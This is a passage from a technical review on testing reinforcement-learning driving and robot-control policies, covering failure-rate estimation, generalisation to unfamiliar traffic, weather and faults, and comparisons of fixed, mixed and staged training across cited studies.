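T/d is undefined when there are no failures, but the test still gives a lower bound on the mean time to failure. If a policy fails with probability p per run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n clean runs, we can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n (the rule of three). If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is then at least a third of the total driving time, with the same confidence. For example, a hundred clean runs of 60 seconds give a lower bound of 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

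Testing a policy for long enough to see it fail can take more episodes than training it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who stopped too soon could easily have concluded that it never fell. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 episodes, and the policy had trained on fewer than 300,000.

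Rare failures also make it hard to choose between policies. When the team compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them. It therefore could not rank those 36, although some were much more reliable than others.

The same study also tested driving policies in TORCS, a racing simulator. Each episode used a new track, and any contact with a wall counted as a failure. Random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to find the first crash of the median policy. To speed up the search, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict from a track's shape how likely the policy was to crash on it. The finished policy crashed too rarely to supply enough examples, so the network learned mainly from the crashes of earlier, weaker versions. For each test, they then drew many tracks at random and ran the policy only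 on the one with the highest predicted risk. This reduced the median search to 5 episodes for driving, and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid.

Those 5 episodes measure how good the search is, not how long the policy drives before it fails. To estimate the failure rate on ordinary tracks, the tester has to give less weight to crashes on tracks the search favoured more. With this correction, 750 driving episodes were enough to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. The speed-up depends on earlier versions of the policy failing in similar ways to the finished one. A simpler method, repeating the starting positions that had caused falls in training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid policies because that policy had learned to handle those positions.

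If people already know which conditions are hard, they can test those first. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) did this on four standard control tasks, none of them road driving. It still spread the tests across the whole range of starting conditions, because a policy can pass a hard case and fail an easier one. Finding the first failure took 63 tests on average instead of 492 in a pole-balancing task, and 525 instead of 1,261 for a walking humanoid.

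### Why the ratio between two policies can change

The measured ratio between two policies' average run lengths depends on the test's time limit as well as on the policies. For example, if two policies have constant failure rates and mean times to failure of 270 and 2,700 seconds, the true ratio is 10. With a 60-second limit, their average run lengths are 54 and 59 seconds, a ratio of 1.1. With a ten-minute limit, they are 241 and 538 seconds, a ratio of 2.2.

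The choice of time limit can even reverse the ranking of policies. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020) plots the share of runs in which a car arrives safely against the time allowed. An aggressive policy did best when little time was allowed. With more time, its share of safe arrivals stopped rising because the remaining runs had ended in collisions, while more cautious driving led to more safe arrivals.

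The mix of test conditions matters just as much, because it can change which policy lasts longer. Suppose policy A averages 1,000 seconds between failures on dry roads and 10 seconds on ice, while policy B averages 500 and 50. If 10% of the driving time is on ice, A averages 92 seconds between failures overall and B averages 263. If only 1% is on ice, A averages 503 seconds and B averages 459.

Which events count as failures can have a larger effect than either. On one set of CARLA routes, the better of the two policies that Sisask and colleagues trained had less than a third of Gigaflow's rate of collisions with other vehicles (0.02 against 0.07), but 220 times its rate of red-light violations (2.20 against 0.01). Most of those violations came from a difference in scoring rules, so a time to failure that included them would be a poor measure of driving skill.

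### Distance driven on an icy track

Few published studies seem to compare driving policies by time, distance or steps to failure across both difficulty levels and training strategies. *DriveMLP* (2026) comes close by training the same network in several ways and reporting average episode length and how often episodes end early in a simple motorway simulator. But the methods differ in how the policy learns, for example by copying demonstrations or by also using rewards, and not in which situations it trains on. Average episode length, like the 54-second average in the first example, also understates differences between good policies.

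*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (Gu, Chitta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training conditions. The team wanted policies that could cope with sudden ice in BeamNG.tech, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. Training directly in BeamNG was impractical because it ran at about two steps per second. Instead, they recorded eight hours of a person driving in the simulator, half on asphalt and half on a mix of asphalt and ice, and used the recordings to train models that predict how the car would move. PPO training with these models in place of the simulator's physics ran at about 6,000 steps per second.

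The policies then drove in BeamNG without further training. They had to follow a recorded racing lap round a 2.765 km circuit with seven patches of ice, and a run failed when the car spun out. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the share of the lap completed over ten runs.

| Model of the car used in training | Trained on asphalt only | Trained on asphalt and ice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 29.6% ± 26.1 | – |
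| Physics-based with a learned correction | 40.4% ± 22.3 | 83.4% ± 15.4 |
| Transformer, learned entirely from data | 19.0% ± 18.5 | 58.7% ± 12.7 |

Adding ice to the training raised the average distance before failure from 1.1 to 2.3 km with the corrected physics model, and from 0.5 to 1.6 km with the transformer. Each difference is about five times its standard error, so chance in the test runs probably doesn't explain it. The two physics-based models trained on asphalt alone differ by only about one standard error, which may be due to chance. The ten runs are repeated test drives, so their spread doesn't show how much the results would change if the team trained each policy again.

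The ratios of roughly two and three are specific to this track. The ice lay in fixed places, so a policy's distance depends mainly on how many patches it got past and how far apart they were. Distance was also capped at one full lap, so if any of the best policy's runs finished the lap, 83.4% understates how far it would drive on average before failing. Without the ice, every policy the team tested completed the lap, so distance could not distinguish them.

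Gu and colleagues also ran a test that counted successes instead of distance. They took 200 recorded traffic scenes with turns and made the road icy after three seconds, using their learned models instead of BeamNG to simulate the driving. Including ice in training raised the transformer policy's success rate from 27.5% to 39.0%, but raised the corrected physics policy's only from 18.0% to 19.5%. The corrected physics policy, which had driven farthest on the track, thus succeeded half as often as the transformer policy in these scenes. The two tests used different simulators, roads and measures, so it is unclear which of these differences changed the order.

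Giving the policies a correct label for the surface, asphalt or ice, did not help. With the label, the corrected physics policy's distance fell from 83.4% to 28.8% of the lap. The transformer policy's fell from 58.7% to 53.5%, which is within the noise. The team's explanation is that the label led the policy to rely on how the training model behaved on ice, and the model was not accurate enough. Without a label, the policy had to respond to signs of sliding, such as sideways speed and rate of turning, which it could still observe in BeamNG.

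The comparison is between training at one level and training on a mix in which the surface switched at random, so it doesn't show whether introducing the ice gradually would have worked better.

### Racing at higher speeds

In *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023) measured how often policies finished a lap as their top speed rose, using a simulator of small racing cars. The policy received distance measurements from a simulated laser scanner ten times a second and chose a steering angle and a speed. The standard reward favoured fast progress close to the centre line, while the alternative favoured actions similar to those of a conventional controller that follows the best racing line and slows down for corners.

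On a 237 m track, policies trained with the standard reward completed all laps at a top speed of 4 m/s, half at 6 m/s and none at 8 m/s. Policies trained with the alternative reward completed 60% of laps at 6 m/s and 40% at 8 m/s. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 20 test laps per run.

Evans and colleagues trained a separate policy for each top speed, so these results don't measure generalisation. The fall from 100% to zero shows that the task became harder to learn, not that a policy trained at 4 m/s failed when it had to drive faster. The choice of reward mattered most at the highest speed, where the policy trained with one reward finished 40% of its laps and the policy trained with the other finished none.

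The figures at 6 m/s are less certain than they look, because the alternative reward's advantage varied widely between two experiments with the same track and top speed. It was 10 percentage points in the first experiment. In the later one, policies trained with the standard reward completed under 25% of laps and those trained with the alternative completed over 75%, a gap of more than 50 points.

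Lap completion also gives a mean distance between crashes if crashes are equally likely everywhere on the track, which is doubtful because corners are harder than straights. With the alternative reward, this distance would be about 464 m at 6 m/s and 258 m at 8 m/s, a drop of 44%. If the car always drove at its top speed, the time between crashes would drop by 58%, from 77 to 32 seconds. When speed increases, time to failure always falls by more than distance to failure, so a study needs to state which measure it uses.

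### Gigaflow and human crash rates

The longest reported interval between incidents is 3 million km, achieved by a Gigaflow policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Incidents were strictly defined to include any collision or departure from the road. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) equates the interval to 17.5 years of continuous driving, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h, typical of city traffic.

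The test was easier than the training in most other respects. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and replaced randomised traffic lights with regular ones. The 50 copies of the policy on each map all had a cautious driving style and started with some space between them. Each copy also drove as if its car were slightly larger than it was, and made 15 decisions a second instead of about three.

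Setting every driver to be cautious probably matters a great deal. Sisask and colleagues built a similar system in which the reward penalised collisions more heavily for some cars than for others. Late in training, about half of all collisions involved a car from the tenth with the lightest penalties, although such cars appeared in only about a fifth of all pairs.

Gigaflow's figure of 17.5 years between incidents is the total driving time divided by the number of incidents. Test episodes lasted ten minutes, so 17.5 years is equivalent to about 920,000 episodes driven by a single car. The figure applies to longer drives only if the failure rate stays the same after the first ten minutes.

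For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco. Gigaflow's interval is at least 3.6 times the first figure and 120 times the second. The two human figures differ by a factor of 33, and the first leaves out crashes nobody reported to the police. Human drivers also have to cope with bad weather, hidden pedestrians and other people's mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that the policy is safer than a person.

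The same policy failed far more often in recorded traffic. In 44,097 eight-second scenarios from the Waymo recordings, with the other cars following a version of IDM, it had 187 collisions, or one every 31 minutes of driving. The team reviewed all 187 and blamed the policy for only five, because in most of the others another car had driven into it or the scenario had begun with a collision. Counting only those five gives one collision in about 20 hours, though with so few events the true average could be anywhere from 8 to 60 hours. Even 60 hours is less than 1/2,500 of 17.5 years.

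## Tests of finished policies in conditions they were not trained on

Researchers measure generalisation directly by training a policy, stopping all learning and then testing it under changed conditions. Many change the traffic density, which a simulator can set with a single number.

### More and less traffic than in training

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, trained policies in CARLA's Town 2 with 20 other vehicles and tested them on ten new routes in the same town with 0, 20 and 40 vehicles. In their method, also called DriveVLM-RL, models that relate images to text supply part of the reward by rating how dangerous each scene looks. The finished policy drives without these models. It receives a bird's-eye map of its surroundings, its own speed and controls, and the next 30 metres of its route.

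The team compared it with two other ways of rewarding a policy. ChatScene-PPO uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving. VLM-RL compares each scene with two fixed sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a crash. The table gives each method's success rate and, in brackets, the mean distance driven divided by the mean number of collisions.

| Other vehicles | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
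|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 (1,950 m) | 0.77 (no collisions) | 0.70 (no collisions) |
| 20, as in training | 0.40 (213 m) | 0.40 (1,381 m) | 0.57 (933 m) |
| 40 | 0.20 (113 m) | 0.27 (198 m) | 0.33 (425 m) |

DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate in traffic but the lowest on empty roads, where it failed 30% of its drives without hitting anything. A drive can fail this way because it also ends if the car strays more than three metres from the lane centre.

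With three training runs and ten routes, each success rate is based on about 30 drives. DriveVLM-RL's lead over ChatScene-PPO at 40 vehicles is four drives, which could easily be chance. The decline in success as traffic increases is much clearer, since ChatScene-PPO completed 27 of 30 drives on empty roads and only 6 of 30 among 40 vehicles.

Unfamiliar conditions can't explain most of that decline. ChatScene-PPO lost 50 percentage points between 0 and 20 vehicles, although it had trained with 20, and another 20 points between 20 and 40. Traffic makes driving harder for any policy, so measuring how much of the last 20 points came from unfamiliarity would have required another policy trained with 40 vehicles.

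VLM-RL also failed differently when the traffic doubled from 20 to 40 vehicles. Most of its failed drives ended without a collision at 20 vehicles, but most ended in one at 40. The success rate does not capture this change. It fell only from 0.40 to 0.27, while the distance driven per collision fell to a seventh. The exact drop in distance per collision is uncertain because VLM-RL had only about three collisions at 20 vehicles.

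### New towns

Huang and colleagues also tested the policies in four other CARLA towns. DriveVLM-RL's success rate fell from 57% in Town 2 to an average of 5.8% in these towns, where VLM-RL averaged 6.8% and ChatScene-PPO 14.3%. DriveVLM-RL's average collision speed was about 5 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for each of the others.

However, these success rates are hard to compare because the routes differ in length. Routes in Town 2 are roughly 200 metres long. In Town 4, which has a large motorway layout, DriveVLM-RL reached its destination in only 7% of drives, but it drove 410 metres on average, more than twice as far as in Town 2. It drove about 430 metres per failure in Town 2 and 440 in Town 4 (mean distance divided by the share of drives that failed). Longer routes could therefore account for nearly all of the drop in success between those two towns.

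The policy failed much sooner in the other towns than on the roads it was trained on. The same calculation gives about 130 metres per failure in Town 1, 110 in Town 3 and 80 in Town 5.

### Traffic density combined with disturbed observations

In some studies, a change in traffic density has little effect until something else goes wrong. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies a left turn across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. Its inputs are the car's speed and heading and the relative positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles.

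During each test, a second network, called the adversary, slightly alters the policy's inputs at every step to provoke a collision. Fan and colleagues limited each alteration to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 and ran 200 episodes per test. At the standard density, the PPO policy completed every turn when its inputs were unaltered, 41% of turns at a limit of 0.01, and 3.5% at 0.03. A policy trained against such an adversary with their own method, IGCARL, completed 87% of turns at 0.05.

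They then tested the finished policies at two other traffic densities, in which a new vehicle arrived each second with probability 0.03 or 0.07. At the smallest disturbance, every method did about equally well at both densities. At a disturbance of 0.03, PPO and two other standard algorithms did worse in the heavier traffic. In that traffic, the success rate of FNI, an earlier method designed for safe driving, fell from about 80% to below 10% as the disturbance grew. IGCARL's success rate stayed relatively stable.

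The two changes can reinforce each other because a collision requires both a wrong action and another car in the way. For example, if a policy pulls out at the wrong moment in 1% of turns, raising the chance that a car is in the way from 20% to 60% raises the collision rate from 0.2% to 0.6%, a difference that would probably not show up in 200 episodes. If disturbed inputs make the policy pull out wrongly in 90% of turns, the same change in traffic raises the collision rate from 18% to 54%.

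The disturbance probably caused most of FNI's decline, though. At the standard density, its success rate also fell from 50% to 7% when the limit rose from 0.03 to 0.05. It is also unclear how the test densities relate to training. The paper gives the standard arrival probability as 0.5. If that figure is right, traffic at both test densities was far lighter than in training.

### Safety constraints that don't depend on density

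Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, found that traffic density had almost no effect. They trained policies in five MetaDrive road layouts, then tested each with fewer and more vehicles, using five training runs.

| Road layout | Vehicles: fewer, as in training, more | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 10, 15, 20 | 99.7%, 99%, 98% |
| Intersection | 20, 30, 40 | 95.5%, 97%, 94% |
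| Roundabout | 20, 30, 40 | 99%, 99%, 98% |
| Bottleneck | 20, 25, 30 | 99%, 99%, 97.8% |
| Tollgate | 30, 40, 45 | 99%, 99%, 99% |

One reason is the method. A learned policy chooses one of five manoeuvres, such as slowing down or changing lanes, but a separate calculation then picks the steering and acceleration. This calculation must obey a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the car may approach danger. In simplified form, let b be the distance to another vehicle minus the distance the car must keep. The rule is

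$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha b.$$

With α = 1 per second, the car may close in at up to 10 m/s when it has 10 metres to spare, but at no more than 1 m/s when it has one metre. The margin b therefore never falls below b(0)e^(−αt), which is always positive, so the car never uses it up. The rule applies separately to each nearby vehicle, so it works the same way for 20 vehicles as for 40. But it needs an accurate model of how the car moves and an available action that satisfies every constraint at once.

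The barrier functions seem to matter more than the learned choice of manoeuvre. When the team chose manoeuvres at random but kept the barrier functions, between 65% and 94% of vehicles still succeeded, depending on the layout. When they replaced the low-level calculation with a standard linear controller without barrier functions, the success rate fell to 14% at the intersection and to zero in the other four layouts. Huang and colleagues' policies had no comparable safeguard.

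The task was also easier in several respects. Every vehicle ran the same policy and obeyed the same constraints, so the extra traffic was cooperative, whereas Huang and colleagues' traffic also included pedestrians and cyclists. Many policies do better among copies of themselves than among other simulated drivers. The simulator supplied exact positions and speeds, which the barrier functions need. Ahmad and colleagues increased the number of vehicles by at most a third, while Huang and colleagues doubled it.

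Even this small change may have had a larger effect than the success rates show. In the merging layout, failures rose about sevenfold, from 0.3% with 10 vehicles to 2% with 20, but results varied by up to two percentage points between training runs, so the increase may be due to chance. At the intersection, trips took about 9% longer with 40 vehicles than with 30, which suggests that the cars avoided some collisions by waiting.

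The same policies were more sensitive to lane width. When lanes at the intersection narrowed from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success fell from 97% to 90%. Cars changing lanes sometimes got stuck or hit the edge of the road. In the other layouts, narrowing the lanes lowered success by at most two percentage points.

### Darkness, rain and fog

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies that had to interpret camera images, unlike the policies above. They used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict what will happen next and trains the policy on those predictions. In CARLA, the car drove on a four-lane motorway among 40 other vehicles. All training took place in bright, clear conditions.

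Jones and colleagues tested the policies at two levels of difficulty. The easier level averaged results from a slightly cloudy, foggy setting and a very cloudy, rainy one. The harder level used dark and very foggy settings, one of them with heavy rain and wind. They trained each version three times and measured the return on a scale where zero is the return of a policy that acts at random.

An image encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into numbers the rest of the policy can use. With an encoder trained from scratch, the return fell by 79% at the weaker level and 87% at the stronger. With DINOv2, which had already been trained on 142 million images and was kept unchanged while the policy learned to drive, the return fell by only 6% and 33%.

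Besides its different earlier training, DINOv2 has about four times as many parameters as the other encoder and received higher-resolution images. But when the team trained all of DINOv2 on driving, its return held up fairly well at the weaker level and collapsed at the stronger one. Size and image resolution therefore cannot fully explain the advantage of the unchanged DINOv2, since both versions shared them. The modified version was also much worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs, which suggests that it had lost features useful in bad weather during driving training.

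The return rises with distance travelled and falls with collisions and unnecessary steering, so a low return doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, since a car that stopped in the fog would also score badly.

### A stunt controller with new settings

One of the largest reported drops in success rate is for the J-turn, a stunt in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a controller with a reported success rate of 90.11%. The controller completed the turn in 18.7% of the paper's trials, or 16.9% when the car also had to have stopped spinning and sliding by the end.

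The controller in *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) is a short list of commands and thresholds, not a reinforcement-learning policy. Language-model agents propose a fixed command for each of the turn's five phases, from reversing to braking, and the conditions for moving to the next phase. One agent checks that the commands are physically possible, and CARLA then simulates the turn. The agents revise the numbers after each attempt, for instance by reducing the steering if the car turned too far, but no neural network changes.

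According to Chandra Shekar and colleagues, the method was developed using only dry asphalt and one starting state. A saloon car finished within 10 degrees of the target in 90.11% of turns. The same method succeeded in only 70.57% of turns with a sports coupé.

The validation consisted of 1,152 CARLA trials, one for every combination of six settings. As the researchers expected, two of the settings made no difference: the time of day and how long the simulation continued after the turn. The trials therefore amount to 192 different conditions, each repeated six times.

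The tests also varied two of the controller's own thresholds, the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading at which it starts to counter-steer, so they changed the controller as well as the conditions. Half of the twelve threshold combinations had no successful trials, which pulled down the average. The best combination succeeded in 56% of trials across all the weather and starting conditions. If the original thresholds were close to that combination, the new conditions alone would account for a drop from about 90% to 56%, which is much smaller than the headline figure.

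The starting state had the strongest effect. No trial succeeded when the turn began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Longer waits gave success rates of 17% to 27%. Leaving out the half-second trials would raise the best combination's success rate from 56% to 75%.

The controller's success rate in different weather did not rise with road grip. It succeeded in 22.6% of trials in rain, where the friction coefficient was 0.6, and in 20.1% on clear and cloudy days, where it was 0.9. In fog, with a coefficient of 0.85, it succeeded in only 4.9%. But the car was already rolling at about 0.5 m/s when the fog trials began, so the fog itself may not have caused the failures.

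The definition of success also changed which settings looked safe. The simulator's built-in score counted a turn as successful if the final heading was within 25 degrees of the target, even if the car had kept rotating after the controller finished. One combination of thresholds did best on this score, with 54% success. It never completed the turn under the stricter test, because the controller typically stopped at 158 degrees and the car reached 180 only by coasting.

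A real car completed two J-turns at about 6 m/s, turning through 179 and 171 degrees. But the simulated cars reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt, so the simulated success rates may be inaccurate for faster turns.

### From ordinary motorway driving to emergencies

A drop in success can mean that the new conditions are unfamiliar, harder, or both. Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025), in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, report enough results to separate the two causes. They trained a policy on 300 scenes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The policy chooses manoeuvres and a conventional controller carries them out. The other vehicles follow fixed paths.

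On 50 other highD scenes, the policy reached its goal in 88% of cases. The team also tested it on three kinds of artificial emergency, with 200 examples of each. It succeeded in 52% of examples when the car ahead braked, in 61.5% when another car cut in and then braked, and in 16% when the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a rapidly braking vehicle.

The 88% success rate is weak evidence of driving skill, because a car that kept its lane and speed succeeded in 92% of the highD scenes. That rule failed in every emergency, so the trained policy had learned more than this. But random manoeuvres succeeded as often as the trained policy in the braking scenes (53%) and more often in the lane-change scenes (24.5%).

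Abdelhamid and colleagues also trained a separate policy on 1,000 scenes of each emergency. These specialists show how difficult each emergency is for a policy that has practised it. Write π_c for a policy trained in condition c, and R(π, c′) for the success rate of policy π in condition c′. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$R(\pi_c, c) - R(\pi_c, c') = \underbrace{R(\pi_c, c) - R(\pi_{c'}, c')}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{R(\pi_{c'}, c') - R(\pi_c, c')}_{\text{lack of practice}}$$

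| Emergency | Specialist's success | Drop from 88%, in points | Difficulty | Lack of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 95.5% | 36.0 | −7.5 | 43.5 |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 69.5% | 26.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Car ahead reveals a braking vehicle | 61.5% | 72.0 | 26.5 | 45.5 |

The braking scenes were no harder than ordinary motorway driving for a policy trained on them, so the whole drop came from lack of training on such scenes. When a car cut in, the difficulty of the scenes explains most of the drop, and even the specialist failed in 30% of them. This division between difficulty and lack of training is approximate, because the specialists had more than three times as many training scenes as the highD policy and the highD test had only 50 scenes.

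### Finding the cause of a drop

Testing a finished policy shows how much performance it loses in each new condition. Testing at enough levels of a condition also shows whether the loss is gradual or sudden, but three levels are rarely enough. In the steering-delay example, tests at 10, 20 and 30 m/s would show only that the limit lies somewhere between 10 and 20 m/s.

Such a test cannot show which part of the training caused the drop in performance. The highD policy may have failed in emergencies because its recordings contained too little hard braking, because 300 scenes were too few, or because keeping the same lane and speed nearly always earned the reward. All three would produce the same low score, but each has a different remedy: adding emergencies, adding more ordinary scenes, or removing scenes that need no action. To find the cause, researchers have to train several policies that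 differ in only one of these respects and test them in the same new conditions.

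## Experiments that compare fixed, mixed and staged training

Few experiments on training strategies vary only which situations the policies train on, how often and in what order, and then run the same tests on every policy. Most of those that come close use small robots, racing games or streets without traffic.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every strategy should get the same amount of training. Counting steps is usually fairer than counting episodes, because PPO updates the network after a fixed number of steps, while the number of episodes depends on route length. A policy that practises 20-metre routes finishes many more episodes in 500,000 steps than one that practises 150-metre routes. When training starts from an existing policy, the steps used to train that policy count too.

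Tests should cover conditions inside and outside each policy's training range. Suppose one policy trains at 30 km/h and another at speeds from 30 to 60 km/h. If the second does better at 50 km/h, that shows only that training at similar speeds helps. A test at 80 km/h shows whether training over a range also helps at speeds neither policy has trained at.

Chance also plays a large part. A network starts with random parameters and meets random situations, so repeating the same training with a new seed (the number that fixes these random choices) can produce a much better or worse policy. If scores vary between training runs with standard deviation σ, and each strategy gets n runs, the difference between two strategies' averages has a standard error of

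$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

If the standard deviation between training runs is 100 points and each strategy is trained five times, the standard error of the difference between two strategies' averages is 63 points. The averages would have to differ by nearly 150 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Running more test episodes doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same five policies per strategy more precisely.

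### No faults, many faults or a single fault

The clearest design is in *Fault-Diagnosis-Aware Adaptive Policy Switching for Robust Map-Free Mobile Robot Navigation* (Yilmaz and Aydogmus, 2026), which simulates a small wheeled robot in a ten-metre square room. The robot's top speed is 0.22 m/s, about a sixth of walking pace, and the room has eight internal walls whose layout changes every episode. The robot observes its own motion, the direction and distance of a target, and 120 distance measurements from a laser scanner. An episode succeeds if the robot comes within half a metre of the target in 200 seconds or less without a collision.

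Six faults can make this harder. Four make some of the scanner's readings go missing, become noisy, show obstacles that aren't there, or stop short of the true distance. The fifth delays the scan, and the sixth delays the robot's response to commands. Each fault has a severity between 0 and 1. At severities of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.75, a delay lasts 0.4, 1 and 1.2 seconds, and the share of missing readings is about 16%, 44% and 58%.

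All the policies used PPO, with three training runs for each strategy. One policy trained without faults for 100,000 episodes. Another trained on a mix of episodes, each with either no fault or one of the six faults at a random severity between 0.15 and 0.75. Yilmaz and Aydogmus then made six copies of the mixed policy and trained each for another 100,000 episodes on one fault at severity 0.55. Each of these specialists trained for 200,000 episodes in total, so the fair comparison is with a mixed policy that also trained for 200,000.

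The table gives average success rates over the six faults, with the standard deviation between training runs. Each specialist drove only with its own fault.

| Training | Episodes | Severity 0.15 | Severity 0.35 | Severity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 100,000 | 93.0% ± 5.7 | 85.7% ± 8.0 | 72.9% ± 4.3 |
| Mix | 100,000 | 94.3% ± 2.5 | 93.4% ± 2.5 | 81.2% ± 2.7 |
| Mix | 200,000 | 92.9% ± 2.1 | 91.1% ± 3.0 | 82.1% ± 4.6 |
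| Mix, then one fault at 0.55 | 200,000 | 91.3% ± 8.1 | 94.4% ± 3.1 | 88.2% ± 4.8 |

With mild faults, the training strategy made no measurable difference. At severity 0.75, the mix beat fault-free training by eight or nine points. The specialists beat the equally long mix by another six, but that is only 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. Their lead is much clearer at 0.55, the level they practised: 95.5% against 88.7%, with spreads of 0.3 and 2.3 points. (Those two averages also include fault-free driving, which the fault-free policy handled on the specialists' behalf.)

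More training on the mix did not close the gap. Yilmaz and Aydogmus trained the 200,000-episode mixed policy further, to a total of between 118 and 154 million steps, about three and a half times as many as before. Its success rate at severity 0.55 went from 88.7% to 88.5%, and its average over the three severities in the table went from 88.7% to 89.5%.

One possible reason is that a policy without memory can't tell which fault it has. But a mixed policy that received the last eight observations did worse, with 83.7% at severity 0.55. That policy had about three times as many parameters and the same training settings, so poor tuning could have hidden any benefit of memory.

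Choosing the right specialist also requires knowing which fault is present. The results in the table use the simulator's own fault label. When a small network instead predicted the fault from recent scans and movements and chose the matching specialist, success at severity 0.55 was 94.5%, one percentage point lower than with the simulator's label.

These tests provide little evidence about performance at untrained severities, because the specialists had met every severity from 0.15 to 0.75 during their first 100,000 episodes. Only the fault-free policy was extrapolating. A separate test used pairs of faults and four new kinds of fault, such as a scan that freezes. The policy trained on the 200,000-episode mix succeeded in 86.8% of these episodes and the guessing system in 90.3%. Most of the guessing system's advantage came from the pairs, where one specialist could often handle the worse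 of two familiar faults.

### What a mix should contain

Drawing situations at random can waste much of the training. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, measured this waste using a simple simulated vehicle that had to dodge obstacles moving in straight lines. To calculate the collision risk of a starting situation, they simulated 121 manoeuvres from it, each with constant forward and turning forces, and took the share that ended in a collision.

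They applied this measure to a common kind of training environment, a box in which five obstacles start at random positions and move in random directions. In 36% of the situations, none of the 121 manoeuvres led to a collision, so there was nothing to avoid. In another 24%, every manoeuvre led to a collision. A vehicle that changed manoeuvre halfway might escape some of these situations, but in many of them a collision was probably unavoidable.

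Hart and Okhrin then used the TD3 algorithm to train 21 policies, one for each combination of seven distributions of collision risk, from mostly safe to mostly dangerous, and three mixes of one, two and three obstacles. They tested every policy on the same 2,000 scenarios, spread evenly over risk levels and numbers of obstacles. Policies succeeded more often when their training included a larger share of dangerous scenarios and more obstacles. A policy trained in the random box handled only 70–75% of the test scenarios, although its longer episodes and different reward may explain part of the gap.

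In a further experiment, each policy trained on only one fifth of the risk range, with ten training runs for each fifth. The policies trained on the lowest risks did clearly worst. The other four groups, including the one trained on the highest risks, did about equally well, but none matched the policies trained on the full range. Hart and Okhrin therefore recommend covering every risk level and giving the high ones much more weight.

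The 21 policies seem to have had one training run each, so small differences between neighbouring mixes mean little. The overall trend is more reliable, because it appeared again in repeat experiments with a wheeled robot and a 320-metre tanker. However, the tests covered the same risk range as the training, so they show how to weight risk levels within that range but do not measure how far beyond it a policy can generalise.

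An earlier experiment did test policies in conditions that none of them had practised. In *MADRaS*, Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2020) introduced a driving simulator built on the racing game TORCS. They trained one policy on a 1,550 kg car, one on a 650 kg buggy, and one on both, choosing the vehicle at random for each episode. All three then drove five other cars on the same track. On average, the policy trained on the heavy car covered 30% of a lap, the buggy policy 1% and the mixed policy 48%.

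Training on only two cars thus improved transfer on average, and adding ice to the training likewise helped on the icy circuit. But results varied widely among the five cars. In one, the heavy-car policy covered 77% of a lap and the mixed policy only 30%. In another, the heavy-car policy covered 0.1%, even though that car had the same mass, centre of gravity and driven wheels as the car the policy had trained on.

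Santara and colleagues explain transfer by how the engine's pulling power changes with its speed. This doesn't account for the 0.1% result, because both engines are in the same group by that measure. The researchers don't report how much results varied between training runs, so some of these results may be due to one particular policy rather than the training strategy.

### Stages that make a hard task learnable

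Training on a random mix gives an untrained policy hard situations from the first episode. If the policy fails all of them in the same way, the reward doesn't distinguish better actions from worse ones. Staged training avoids this by starting with tasks that the policy sometimes completes.

Santara and colleagues compared direct and staged training on Spring, a 22.1 km track with many bends, slopes and changes of surface. One policy trained on Spring from the start. Two others trained first on Alpine-1 or Corkscrew, then on Spring. All three used the same total number of training steps. The main metric is the average share of a lap the car covered before the run ended, so it measures distance to failure, up to one lap.

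| Training | Share of lap covered | Average distance | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring only | 0.18 | 4.0 km | 0% |
| Alpine-1, then Spring | 0.57 | 12.6 km | 27% |
| Corkscrew, then Spring | 0.54 | 11.9 km | 46% |

Training first on another track tripled the distance covered. The two staged policies covered similar distances on average but failed at different points. The Corkscrew policy either finished the lap or failed early, after about 15% of it on average. The Alpine-1 policy finished less often, but its failed runs covered about 41% of a lap.

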